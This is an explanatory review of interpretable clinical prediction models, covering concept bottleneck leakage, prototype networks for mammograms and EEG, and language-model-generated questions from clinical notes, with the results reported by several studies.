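Real correctors also make mistakes. With the right list and a simulated expert who was 80% accurate, checking one uncertain part raised the score from 84.5% to 88.6%, but checking all of them raised it only to 86.0%. So it matters which findings the expert is asked to check, and how many. A language model that was also about 80% accurate was much less useful than the expert, because its errors were concentrated on the part that most often needed correcting.

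### Leakage

A finding's score can contain information beyond the finding itself, and $f$ can learn to use it. This is called leakage. Suppose a model has a finding "fluid around the lung" but none for a mass, and $g$ gives about 0.91 to patients whose fluid comes from heart failure and about 0.97 to those whose fluid comes from cancer. A radiologist reads both scores as "fluid, almost certainly", but a flexible $f$ could put its cut-off at 0.94 and tell the two diseases apart. The explanation would then give fluid as the reason for the cancer diagnosis, although the diagnosis actually depended on a small difference in the score that no named finding describes.

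Joint training encourages leakage, since any signal in the scores that improves the diagnosis lowers the loss. When $\lambda$ is small, the penalty for leakage is small too. Leakage may explain some of joint training's advantage over the other schemes in Koh and colleagues' bird test. Independent training protects better against leakage when the findings are recorded as yes or no, because $f$ never sees in-between scores during training.

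Corrections can expose leakage because they overwrite the extra signal in a model's scores. In another robot test, a program labelled the body parts in the training data, as developers often do to save money. The plain bottleneck model was 71.9% accurate before any corrections and 53.6% accurate after every body part it was unsure of had been set to its true value. Skirzyński and colleagues also tried rounding the model's scores to yes or no. This changed none of its stated findings, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. They saw the same kind of drop on two real datasets. A hospital could run this rounding test on any concept bottleneck model without new labels.

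The evidence on leakage in Parveen and Zia's final model is mixed. Replacing predicted ratings with the radiologists' own generally raised the AUROC, to 0.893 with five of the six replaced, but in one group of patients the predicted ratings did better than the real ones (0.876 against 0.856 in one run). Leakage could explain this, as could unusual ratings in that group. They also tested for leakage directly by training small networks to predict each rating from the features meant for another. Some success is normal even without leakage, because a spiculated nodule usually has a poor margin as well, so they subtracted how well the true ratings predict one another. The excess was close to zero.

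An extreme case arises when both steps are linear. If $g$ multiplies an image's numbers by one matrix and $f$ multiplies the result by another, the two matrices collapse into one:

$$\hat{y} = W_f W_c h = W h$$

When both steps are linear, the findings in between need not mean anything. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, using everyday photographs in 100 categories. A linear bottleneck model scored above 85% when its concepts were random strings of letters, and did equally well with vocabulary from Roman law. When they added a ReLU between two layers of $g$, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points, but it stayed far above the 1% expected from guessing. The Mayo Clinic model also used a linear mapping followed by a linear last step, so its near-equal AUROC is weak evidence that the 34 named findings account for its predictions.

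### Side channels and distillation

Designers can recover accuracy by letting some information bypass the findings. They add unnamed units next to the named ones, or replace each finding's score with a list of numbers. On the machine-labelled robots, a model of the second type scored 84.8%, compared with 71.9% for the plain model. Correcting its uncertain findings left the score at 84.8%, partly because the model was rarely unsure. But $f$ now receives information that no clinician can read, and correcting a finding no longer guarantees that the model stops using what was wrong. TRACE has a milder version of this problem. Tarek and colleagues note that the list of numbers it passes on for each tumour measurement may carry more information than the measurement itself.

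Tapli and colleagues instead tried distillation, which adds no hidden units. A black-box model, the teacher, first learns the task. The last step of the bottleneck model then learns from both the true labels and the teacher's full set of probabilities. The probabilities contain more information than a label, for example that a picture of a wolf also looks somewhat like a dog. On the 100 categories, distillation raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, about a third of the way to the teacher's 91.3%. On a harder test with 365 kinds of scene, it raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, about an eighth of the way to the teacher's 47.3%.

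The choice of image network and of the model that scores the concepts mattered more. With the strongest pair, the bottleneck model reached 96.1% and the unrestricted one 96.6%. None of these images were medical, and less training data is available for medical images. Distillation also changed only the last step, so its gains must come from information already in the concept scores. Some of that information could be leakage, a question Tapli and colleagues leave open.

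### The cost of labels, and the wrong named evidence

A model that names ten findings needs ten labels for every training image in addition to the diagnosis. Skirzyński and colleagues counted the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020. The most popular, used in 72 papers, was a collection of bird photographs. Most medical collections with findings labelled by people are small. One has 3,230 skin images with 48 findings, and another has 200 images of moles with 7. A collection of 224,316 chest X-rays has 14 findings, but software extracted the labels from reports, and they contain errors and gaps. Concept models for clinical notes also need labels for each finding, but a language model can supply them by answering fixed questions about the text.

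Reports can supply findings on a much larger scale. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, extracted 376,194 distinct observations from CT reports and used them to describe scans. They then trained simple classifiers for 221 diagnoses in patients' records and found the observation closest to what each classifier had learned. A phrase about calcium in the aorta and heart arteries was the closest match for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Calcium builds up with age, so the classifiers were probably estimating the patients' ages.

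The evidence here had a clear medical name but was still a shortcut. Because it was named, the researchers could remove it. For 86 of the diagnoses, they restricted the classifier to observations that clinicians had accepted as relevant, and the average AUROC rose from 0.741 to 0.751.

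## Image models that compare a patient with known cases

A prototype model compares a new image with learned example images or image parts, and bases its prediction on how closely they match instead of on a list of named findings. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, argue that this appeals to clinicians, who often recall typical cases when making a judgement. Bektaş and Gönen would like the examples to be real patients, so that a doctor can look at their records.

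Many of these networks descend from ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 for everyday photographs, such as pictures of birds.

### How the comparison works

A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of cells, each with a list of numbers that describes one region. A prototype is a list of the same length. For each cell $l$ and prototype $j$, the model computes the squared distance between the cell's list $z_l$ and the prototype $p_j$, then converts it into a similarity:

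$$d_{jl} = \lVert z_l - p_j \rVert^2, \qquad s_{jl} = \log\frac{d_{jl} + 1}{d_{jl} + \epsilon}$$

The similarity is highest when the two lists are identical and approaches zero as the distance between them grows. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when that distance is zero.

Suppose a model sorts breast masses by their edges. It has two prototypes, (1, 0) from a mass with spiky edges and (0, 1) from a mass with smooth edges. The new image has three cells, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

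| Cell | Its numbers | Similarity to the spiky prototype | Similarity to the smooth prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 3.53 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

Cell 1 differs from the spiky prototype by 0.1 in each number, so the squared distance is 0.02 and the similarity is log(1.02/0.03), or 3.53. ProtoPNet keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, 3.53 for spiky and 1.08 for smooth, and a final layer adds them up with learned weights. If a match counts 0.5 towards the prototype's own type and −0.5 towards the other, spiky edges score 0.5 × 3.53 − 0.5 × 1.08 = 1.22, and smooth edges score −1.22. Exponentiating both scores and dividing each result by the sum of the two gives a 92% probability of spiky edges. The similarities to each prototype also form a heatmap, and the one for the spiky prototype is brightest at cell 1.

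Training adds two terms to the usual loss. The first is smaller when some cell of each image is close to a prototype of the image's own class, and the second is smaller when the image's cells are far from the prototypes of other classes. Training also periodically replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same class, so that each prototype corresponds to part of a real image, which the software can display beside the patient's. The network still ends with a weighted sum, as in the Mayo formula, but the variables are similarities to the prototypes.

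### Thirty marked mammograms

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) presents the mammogram network that Grote uses as an example of moderate interpretability. The researchers started with 1,136 images of breast masses from 484 patients at Duke University's health system. Radiologists had drawn a box around each mass, and one radiologist had labelled its edge. The researchers kept 516 images in which the edge was spiculated (spiky), indistinct (blurred) or circumscribed (sharply outlined), and set aside 78 of these for testing.

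Barnett and colleagues first tried plain ProtoPNet, which scored well on validation images but based its predictions on regions that had nothing to do with the edge of the mass. They couldn't collect far more images, so a radiologist marked the relevant parts of the edge on 30 of the images they had. A new term in the loss then penalised a prototype for responding outside the marked area, or anywhere in an image with a different kind of edge. On images without these marks, the penalty applied outside the box around the mass. They also averaged the nine best-matching cells out of 196 instead of keeping only the best one, which made training less sensitive to the position of any single cell.

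The final model has 11 prototypes. It computes the chance of cancer from the three edge scores alone:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{-16\,y_{\text{circumscribed}} - 10\,y_{\text{indistinct}} + 6\,y_{\text{spiculated}} - 155}{100}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts the result to a probability. Scores of −10, −5 and 5, in the order of the formula, give a 70% chance of cancer, and scores of 5, −5 and −10 give 8%. The edge types therefore act as a small concept bottleneck. The researchers trained this last formula separately to keep the cancer labels from influencing the edge scores, which prevents one form of leakage. A radiologist might question the −10, because a blurred edge is usually a warning sign. But when one of the three scores rises, the others tend to fall, so one coefficient is hard to judge alone.

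The table compares the model with VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, and with the original ProtoPNet. The last two columns give the share of the most strongly highlighted pixels that fell on the mass and on the part of the edge the radiologist marked. Grad-CAM produced the highlighting for VGG-16.

| Model | Edge type, AUROC | Malignancy, AUROC | Highlight on the mass | Highlight on the marked edge |
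|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 | 0.84 | 94% | 41% |
| VGG-16 | 0.947 | 0.87 | 45% | 21% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.911 | not reported | 51% | 24% |

IAIA-BL did no worse than VGG-16 on edge type and scored 0.03 lower on malignancy. The preprint therefore includes the comparison that Grote found missing. The malignancy test had only 75 images, and the uncertainty range for IAIA-BL ran from 0.74 to 0.94, so the true difference could be zero or several times larger than 0.03. The edge-type comparison slightly favoured VGG-16, because the researchers chose its best version using the test results.

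The highlighting scores partly measure whether training achieved what the extra loss asked for, and like any heatmap they concern location only.

Barnett and colleagues point out that a more accurate malignancy score would seldom change a doctor's recommendation, because doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of cancer. In their view, a model would have to show the reasons for its score to spare some women a biopsy.

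### Brain recordings, with clinicians as users

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and intensive care units use it to catch seizures and other harmful patterns. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022; journal version 2024), Barnett, Guo and colleagues trained a prototype network to sort EEG samples into six classes. They used 50,697 samples from 2,711 patients and took the majority vote of each sample's raters as the correct answer. On average, any two raters agreed only 52% of the time.

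Each prototype in this network is a whole 50-second recording rather than part of one. Some prototypes belong to two classes because one pattern can blend into another. The average AUROC was 0.91 at the original hospital and 0.85 on 1,500 samples from another hospital.

The network also beat SPaRCNet, the best black box for the task at the time. Barnett and colleagues had started from SPaRCNet's weights and trained them further. The result shows that adding a prototype layer to a good black box need not reduce its accuracy, but the layer may not have caused the gain, since more training might have improved SPaRCNet too.

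Eight people then classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, none of them an EEG expert. Half had the model's help in the first round and half in the second. Average accuracy was 47% without the model and 71% with it, and all eight improved. They took slightly longer per sample with the model, 32 seconds instead of 25.

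The result is strong evidence that the system helps non-experts, at least on samples like these, which the researchers chose because experts agreed about them. It is weak evidence that the prototypes contributed, because the screen showed a similar EEG next to a bar chart of the model's predictions, and nobody saw the bar chart alone. A black box with the same accuracy might have helped as much.

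### Prototypes that explain nothing

The term "prototype" now covers a lot of work that has little to do with explanation. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found 486 studies of prototypes in medical imaging up to November 2026, analysed 101 of them closely, and counted how many show users the matching image parts or whole cases.

| Task | Studies | Show matching parts or cases |
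|---|---|---|
| Classification, such as diagnosis | 22 | 17 |
| Segmentation, or outlining organs and lesions | 27 | 0 |
| Other, such as survival prediction and report writing | 52 | 9 |

In 19 of the 27 segmentation studies, the network computes its prototypes as it needs them. For example, it might average the numbers for all the grid cells inside a liver that somebody has outlined on one scan, then label each region of a new scan by its distance from that average. This saves a great deal of labelling, but the average doesn't correspond to any particular image.

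Other methods use prototypes only during training, to pull images of the same class together, which helps when labelled scans are scarce. The developers then discard the prototypes, so the finished network does not compare a patient with anything. Seven of the segmentation studies and two of the classification studies work this way. One of these two classification studies starts its prototypes from written descriptions of diseases, but it makes its predictions with an ordinary network and a linear last layer, so the descriptions do not make the predictions readable.

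Le and colleagues selected classification and segmentation studies that introduced new methods, so their counts reflect what researchers have designed, not what hospitals use. The survey also excludes one-dimensional signals, so it doesn't cover the EEG studies.

### The claim of equal accuracy

Several of the surveyed studies report that prototype models match black boxes on their benchmarks, but Le and colleagues say this requires more complicated designs and training. Training IAIA-BL, for example, takes 50 hours on one graphics processor. It cycles through three stages until the loss settles, then adds a fourth. The developers also have to choose the number of prototypes and the weight of each extra loss term, and a radiologist has to mark images.

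These comparisons are often poorly controlled, because a new prototype model usually differs from the models it is compared with in its underlying network, pretraining and data as well as in its prototypes. Le and colleagues recommend testing each model against the same network without the prototype layer, using the same data and amount of training. This would directly measure any accuracy lost by adding the prototype layer.

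Some of the accuracy also comes from outside the prototypes. One group of mammogram researchers trained a prototype network to imitate a black-box model, then averaged the two models' outputs for each patient. The averaged prediction may be accurate, but the prototypes account for only part of it.

Only four of the 26 studies of models that show parts or cases report results on data from a source not used in training. This leaves little evidence that such models perform more consistently at other hospitals, a hope that was part of Grote's case for them.

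*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) describes newer methods that extract prototypes from a trained network without retraining it. One of them splits the network's last layer into image parts and, by construction, preserves its accuracy. But the original training did not encourage the network to keep its cells close to recognisable examples, so the resulting prototypes may be harder to interpret.

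### Whether the match means what a doctor thinks it means

Barnett and colleagues credit the EEG network with "perfect fidelity" because a prototype model displays the exact weighted sum it computes. The accompanying picture can still mislead, because a cell's numbers depend on much more of the image than the square on the screen. In VGG-16, a cell in a 14 × 14 grid corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, but its numbers depend on a window 196 pixels wide. A box drawn around a spiky edge could have a high similarity score because of something on the far side of the breast. One retinal model in the survey avoids this problem by using BagNet, whose cells depend only on small patches.

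Experiments can check this. Removing the highlighted region should lower the similarity to the prototype, and removing the prototype should change the prediction. Only four of the 26 studies tested faithfulness this way, and none tested both links. In one of the four, the researchers added artifacts to images, switched off prototypes and measured how the predictions changed. Their design has a practical advantage over a heatmap on a black-box model because a clinician can see and disable a prototype that turns out to be a text marker on the film or a coloured patch on the skin.

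Most of the studies also never tested their explanations with clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) made the comparison that the EEG study lacked, though on a different task. Ten sonographers estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a prototype model's predictions, and then with its prototypes as well. According to Le and colleagues, the predictions cut the average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, and adding the prototypes did not reduce it significantly further. The four prototypes shown covered about 80% of the model's reasoning on average, so the explanation was incomplete.

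Even a faithful match does not show why the two regions are similar. In the toy example, cell 1 matched the spiky prototype because both of its numbers were close to the prototype's, but neither number corresponds to a named feature. With 512 numbers, the match could come from the spikes, the brightness of the tissue, the grain of the film or a mixture of these. A radiologist who sees two spiky edges side by side will naturally assume that the spikes were the reason. If she is wrong, she has misunderstood the match even though the explanation correctly shows which region matched. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this problem for EEG, where a clinician "must still infer" how much qualities such as amplitude contributed to the similarity.

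Doctors don't always see a likeness. *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* applied ProtoPNet to breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin slices. The radiologist who reviewed the explanations found that they didn't match the signs radiologists learn to look for. She suggested that the network might be using a different range of grey values than radiologists do. Those values could reflect a real signal that people overlook or a quirk of the scanner, and the matched pictures don't show which.

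One remedy is to build the clinician's criteria into the measure of similarity. The model in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) does this for the brief spikes that epilepsy can cause between seizures. It compares a recording with its nearest stored examples, using a measure that depends on the shape of the spike and where on the scalp it appears. Its developers report that a user study supported the match with clinical intuition. For models without such criteria, researchers could vary one quality of the image at a time. They could blur the edge of a mass and, separately, change its brightness, to see which edit lowers the similarity to the spiky prototype.

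## Turning clinical notes into questions a simple model can use

With clinical notes, a question in plain words can name the quality being measured, whereas a radiologist looking at two matched pictures has to guess which quality they share. In a concept bottleneck for text, a language model, which is a large transformer trained on text and able to follow written instructions, reads each patient's notes and answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. A short logistic regression then predicts the outcome from the answers, coded as ones and zeros.

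Nobody can follow how the language model arrived at "yes", but a person can check the answer against the note, and the rest of the prediction is arithmetic with visible weights.

### From a question to a number

McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, tried this with Flan-T5, an open language model from Google. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. The simplest way to turn a question into a variable is to record 1 if "yes" is the most likely next word and 0 otherwise. The alternative keeps the model's uncertainty:

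$$f_n = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" has 0.10, the value is 0.75. Long notes didn't fit into Flan-T5, so the researchers split them into up to four pieces and kept the highest value from any piece. A single mention of kidney disease is therefore enough to produce a high value, but a single misread passage is too.

They tested the method on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, with ten questions about common diagnoses and two general ones. For predicting death in hospital, the AUROC was 0.719 when the answers were ones and zeros and 0.806 when they were fractions. But fractions allow the leakage described for image models. A value of 0.2 for kidney disease, for example, may partly reflect how ill the patient sounds overall.

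In another test, a radiologist wrote 105 questions for sorting chest X-ray reports. One asked about a dark area at the top of the lung, a sign of a collapsed lung. Collapse can leave nearby tissue airless, yet a "yes" lowered the predicted chance that the report listed airless tissue. McInerney and colleagues suspect that radiologists who have found something as urgent as a collapsed lung often don't mention the lesser finding. If so, the regression had learned a habit of report writing, which was visible because each weight belonged to a specific question and this one was negative when a positive weight was expected.

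### Where the questions come from

CHiLL needs someone who knows what to ask, and there are very many possible questions. For smoking alone, they could ask whether a patient smokes now, has ever smoked or is trying to quit.

One solution is to have a language model propose the questions. *ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) gave a model 1,000 intensive care admission notes, half of them from patients who died. For each note, the model proposed 20 questions and scored their importance between 0 and 1. The researchers merged duplicates among the 20,000 proposals and kept the 50 questions with the highest total scores. The method takes a single pass, but it never checks whether a question improves the prediction.

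Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, select questions by trial instead. Their program starts with a few questions, drops one, and has the language model propose replacements after seeing a summary of half the data. The other half of the data decides whether a replacement gets in. In the simplest version, the program accepts it with probability

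$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{p(\text{held-out outcomes} \mid \text{new questions})}{p(\text{held-out outcomes} \mid \text{old questions})}\right)$$

The program always accepts a new set of questions if the model assigns the held-out outcomes a higher probability with it than with the current set. If the probability is half as high, the program accepts the new set half the time, which keeps the search from getting stuck. The search produces a collection of question sets, and a question that appears in most of them has stronger support than one that appears in a few.

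A hospital's model for predicting readmission after heart failure had an AUROC of 0.60 using laboratory and nursing data. Adding the answers to four questions about the notes raised it to 0.64 on 500 new patients, with an uncertainty range of 0.58 to 0.70, so the true gain could be zero. Four clinicians rated the questions' relevance at 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.1 or less for variables from other methods. Some questions were about things the hospital could change, such as whether staff had scheduled follow-up appointments.

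### Questions that contain the answer

A question can be easy to read and still be a bad variable. McInerney and colleagues warn that "Is the patient at risk of death?" would predict death well but only restates the task, which moves the opaque judgement from the prediction into the variable. One of their own two general questions, whether the condition is life-threatening, comes close to this. Adding both general questions raised the AUROC for death from 0.752 to 0.806.

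Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) faced a more serious version of this problem in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*. Doctors often fail to record acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, which makes past cases hard for researchers to find. In a study of 1,953 intensive care patients, their model combined structured measurements with eight yes-or-no answers that a language model took from discharge summaries, X-ray reports and heart ultrasound reports. The answers improved the accuracy measures by about 8–10%. Compared with a concept bottleneck model without them, missed cases fell from 77 to 22, while false alarms rose from 46 to 55.

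The language model's answers partly reconstruct the evidence behind the labels, which makes it hard to accept Narain and colleagues' argument that text reduces leakage because clinicians write it independently of the labels. One of the eight questions is whether the patient had ARDS, based on an overall impression, and the model answers it from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay. The clinician who assigned the labels had also reviewed the patients' notes, X-ray reports and ultrasound reports. This matters less for finding old cases in an archive, which was the study's purpose, than for a bedside warning.

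Anyone can find the suspicious question on the list, and a user can overrule the language model's answer to it. For one patient without ARDS, the language model reported both pneumonia and ARDS, which caused a false alarm. Changing the ARDS answer to "no" corrected the prediction. However, the final prediction comes from a small neural network, so users can't interpret the weights behind that change.

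### HACHI's loop of proposing, answering and selecting

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, a largely overlapping group at the University of California, San Francisco, added regular review by people. Their system, HACHI, builds a formula in four steps:

1. A language model lists short phrases from each note, with synonyms and broader terms. A regression finds the phrases most associated with the outcome.
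2. The language model turns those phrases into a first set of five or ten questions and answers them for every note. A logistic regression predicts the outcome from the answers, with a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero.
3. The program takes out one question and finds the phrases that best explain what the remaining questions get wrong. The language model uses these phrases to propose replacements.
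4. The language model answers each candidate for every note. The program fits a regression with each candidate in turn and compares their AUROCs on patients not used for fitting. The best one replaces the old question if it scores higher.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat for each question in turn. The instructions rule out questions that join two separate ideas, questions whose answer is nearly always yes, and vague questions, such as whether the patient is "experiencing difficulty".

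Clinicians and data scientists then review the questions, the weights, each patient's answers and the wrong predictions on a web page. They change the instructions, data or program and rerun the whole process. Each round took one to two hours, and three or four rounds were enough.

### Head injury: a leaked scan result and a gap between campuses

The first test was to recognise traumatic brain injury in children who arrive at an emergency department after a blow to the head. A CT scan shows the injury, but its radiation slightly raises the risk of cancer. American hospitals widely use the PECARN rule, a short list of signs such as altered mental state and loss of consciousness, to decide which children can skip the scan. Feng and colleagues selected 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without from two campuses, Oakland and Mission Bay. They left out notes written after the scan and limited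 the formula to five questions.

The first round reached an AUROC of 0.92, which looked too good. One question was whether the note mentioned a brain bleed, and a "yes" multiplied the odds of injury by 5.7. Doctors usually learn of a bleed from the scan, so this information should not have been in the notes. The team found that many of the children had come from other hospitals, where they had already been scanned. Removing these children left 304 cases.

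Another question was whether the note mentioned a Glasgow Coma Scale score, which measures how conscious a patient is. The answer didn't depend on the score's value, so the formula was using the way staff wrote the note as a sign of injury. The team changed the instructions to require questions about the patient. Highlighting words might not have exposed either problem, since "bleed" and "Glasgow" both look sensible in a head injury note.

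The second round scored 0.90, but now a normal coma score in a child aged two or older raised the predicted risk. The team then accepted a question only if its weight had the sign the language model expected on clinical grounds. This made the formula more believable, but it may also have hidden a problem. If staff write down normal scores more often for children who worry them, the unexpected sign was a clue that note-writing habits were still affecting the formula.

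The third round also scored 0.90, with sensible questions and signs. The team then checked the campuses separately and found an AUROC of 0.93 at Oakland and 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland, a trauma centre that receives more severe cases, supplied about three quarters of the patients. Loss of consciousness separated injured from uninjured children well there but not at Mission Bay. In the fourth round, the team weighted the two campuses equally when fitting the model. The AUROC was then 0.91 overall, still 0.93 at Oakland, and 0.80 at Mission Bay. Loss of consciousness now multiplied the odds of injury by about 5, down from about 77.

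The final formula adds 1.58 for loss of consciousness, 0.73 for altered mental state, 0.25 for headache and 0.08 for head trauma, and subtracts 0.22 for a normal gait. "Head trauma" is an odd choice, because the answer was "yes" for 95% of the children and the instructions forbid such questions. The team found that the other 5% included children with no reliable history, such as an abandoned child.

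On the same notes, the new formula had an AUROC of 0.91 and the PECARN rule had 0.75. Most of this improvement was possible without the repeated rounds. The team also fitted a model on a list of factors drawn up once, from the candidates that PECARN's developers had considered and suggestions by OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, and it scored 0.88. The comparison with PECARN is unfair because the rule's developers wanted to miss almost no clinically important injury, while the outcome here was a diagnosis code.

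The appendix compares the models at a cut-off that catches about 90% of the injured children, or as close to that as each allows.

| Model | Injured children caught | Uninjured children cleared |
|---|---|---|
| PECARN rule | 94% | 56% |
| List drawn up once | 91% | 64% |
| HACHI, round 1 | 91% | 48% |
| HACHI, round 4 | 91% | 81% |

The leaky first round had the highest AUROC of any model and cleared the fewest children at this cut-off. The 81% in the last row has an uncertainty range of about 55% to 88%. Few emergency doctors would use a cut-off that misses one injured child in ten, and the table doesn't show results for a stricter one.

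### Kidney injury after surgery

The second test was to predict which adults would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within seven days of general surgery. Feng and colleagues used the anaesthetist's notes from before the operation for 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who did not. They allowed ten questions and afterwards tested each round's formula on patients from a later period.

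| Round | What changed | AUROC, 2016 to March 2024 | AUROC, April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Default instructions, about the patient only | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Questions about the operation allowed | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Precise definitions required, medications allowed | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Most of the gain came from one human remark, that the type of surgery often matters more for the kidneys than the patient's characteristics do. The researchers attribute the third round's rise to more precise definitions, which should make the answers more consistent. However, the score in the later period fell from 0.77 to 0.76, which doesn't confirm this explanation. Clear definitions could still help different clinicians answer the questions the same way.

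The Kheterpal index, the best-known readable score for this problem, reached 0.64 to 0.66 on the main data and 0.67 in the later period. A list of 30 factors that OpenEvidence suggested in one go reached 0.70 on the main data and 0.67 in the later period. The later period is the better test because, after each round, reviewers could see results on held-out patients from the main period and adjust the system in response.

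The final formula is short enough to print in full. The last column is the odds ratio for a "yes".

| Question | Weight | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 1.05 | 2.9 |
| Major or high-risk surgery | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Fast heart rate | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| Active infection throughout the body | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| Heart failure | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sleep apnoea | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| Urgent or emergency surgery | 0.50 | 1.6 |
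| Obesity | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| High blood pressure | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Minimally invasive surgery, such as keyhole surgery | −0.74 | 0.5 |

For a patient with chronic kidney disease who is about to have keyhole surgery, and whose other eight answers are "no", the sum is 1.05 − 0.74 = 0.31. The odds of kidney injury are therefore $e^{0.31}$, or about 1.4, times those of a patient with ten "no" answers. If the surgeon plans major open surgery instead, the sum is 1.05 + 0.91 = 1.96, and the odds are about 7 times those of the patient with ten "no" answers.

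These numbers can be used to compare patients, but not to estimate a patient's risk. Half the patients in the data had a kidney injury, whereas Feng and colleagues put the usual rate after surgery at 2% to 25%. A hospital would have to adjust the formula's constant to match its own rate before using the percentages as risk estimates.

A clinician could answer the ten questions at the bedside without a language model, which would be an advantage over a black-box model. But the weights come from a language model's answers about notes, where a condition that nobody wrote down counts as absent. A clinician who asks every patient about sleep apnoea will get more "yes" answers than the language model did from the notes, so the weight of 0.51 may no longer fit.

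Both formulas come from past records at a single academic medical centre, and the researchers say the formulas need testing on new patients as they receive care. The researchers also don't know whether a different team of reviewers would have written similar questions.

### What a misreading does to the formula

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, use a similar loop outside medicine and point out that a wrong answer enters the data the regression learns from. The error therefore affects the weights as well as the prediction for that patient. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have kidney disease and 30% of them develop an injury, compared with 10% of the rest. The true odds ratio is 3.9. If the language model overlooks a quarter of the patients with kidney disease, the odds ratio in the data falls to 3.4. If it also reports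 kidney disease in a tenth of the patients without it, the odds ratio falls to 2.4. A doctor who takes the resulting weight as the true effect of kidney disease will underestimate that effect.

The remedy is to check a sample by hand. Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes*, predicted which patients would die or need a breathing tube again within a week of its removal. A small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, extracted 15 features from respiratory therapists' notes, such as the strength of the patient's cough. The researchers compared its extractions from 200 notes with labels that two lung specialists had reviewed. The F1 score ranged from 0.52 for spontaneous coughing to 0.99 for thick sputum. They dropped the features that the model extracted poorly or that mostly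 repeated others.

The notes were also often incomplete, recording cough strength for only 11% of the 3,243 patients and whether air leaked around the tube for 5%. Adding the note features raised the best models' AUROC by 0.019, or by 0.051 when Chaiken and colleagues trained only on patients who had such notes.

For HACHI, Feng and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that GPT models extract medical facts accurately, and on reviewers who can inspect individual answers. The appendix shows that the language model answers with a probability between 0 and 1 rather than yes or no, so its answers could carry some leakage. The risk is smaller than in jointly trained image models because the language model isn't trained on the outcome. The rounding test that Skirzyński and colleagues ran on image models would show whether this leakage matters.

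### The price of reading only the answers

Feng and colleagues compared HACHI only with other readable models, not with a black-box model trained on the same notes, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using the ten questions. The earlier studies did include comparisons with black-box models.

| Study and task | Reading the full text | Reading only the answers | Loss in AUROC |
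|---|---|---|---|
| McInerney and colleagues, death in hospital, 12 questions | 0.874 | 0.806 | 0.068 |
| McInerney and colleagues, readmission, 12 questions | 0.661 | 0.626 | 0.035 |
| McInerney and colleagues, X-ray reports, 105 questions | 0.991 | 0.889 | 0.102 |
| K and colleagues, death in intensive care, Llama models | 0.889 | 0.860 | 0.029 |
| K and colleagues, death in intensive care, Qwen models | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.013 |

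In the first three rows, the full-text model is a version of BERT trained on clinical notes. A model using counts of 30,000 words predicted death about as well as BERT and readmission better (0.694), even though word counts handle negation poorly. But 30,000 weights are too many for a person to interpret. The drop in performance on X-ray reports is probably exaggerated, because software extracted the labels from the same reports.

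The losses in the last two rows are small, but these models are only partly readable. In *ClinStructor*, another language model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, reads the 50 questions and answers as text and makes the final prediction. Some of the questions are as open as "what is the patient's physical exam status?", so an answer can contain much of the original note. The rows show the loss from replacing the note with the answers, and a short formula that predicted from those answers might lose more. K and colleagues acknowledge that users can see which facts went in but not how each one affected the prediction. One model's AUROC rose from 0.741 with ten questions to 0.849 with twenty, while the other did nearly as well with ten as with fifty. The language models in both studies are old, and newer ones would probably read the notes more accurately.

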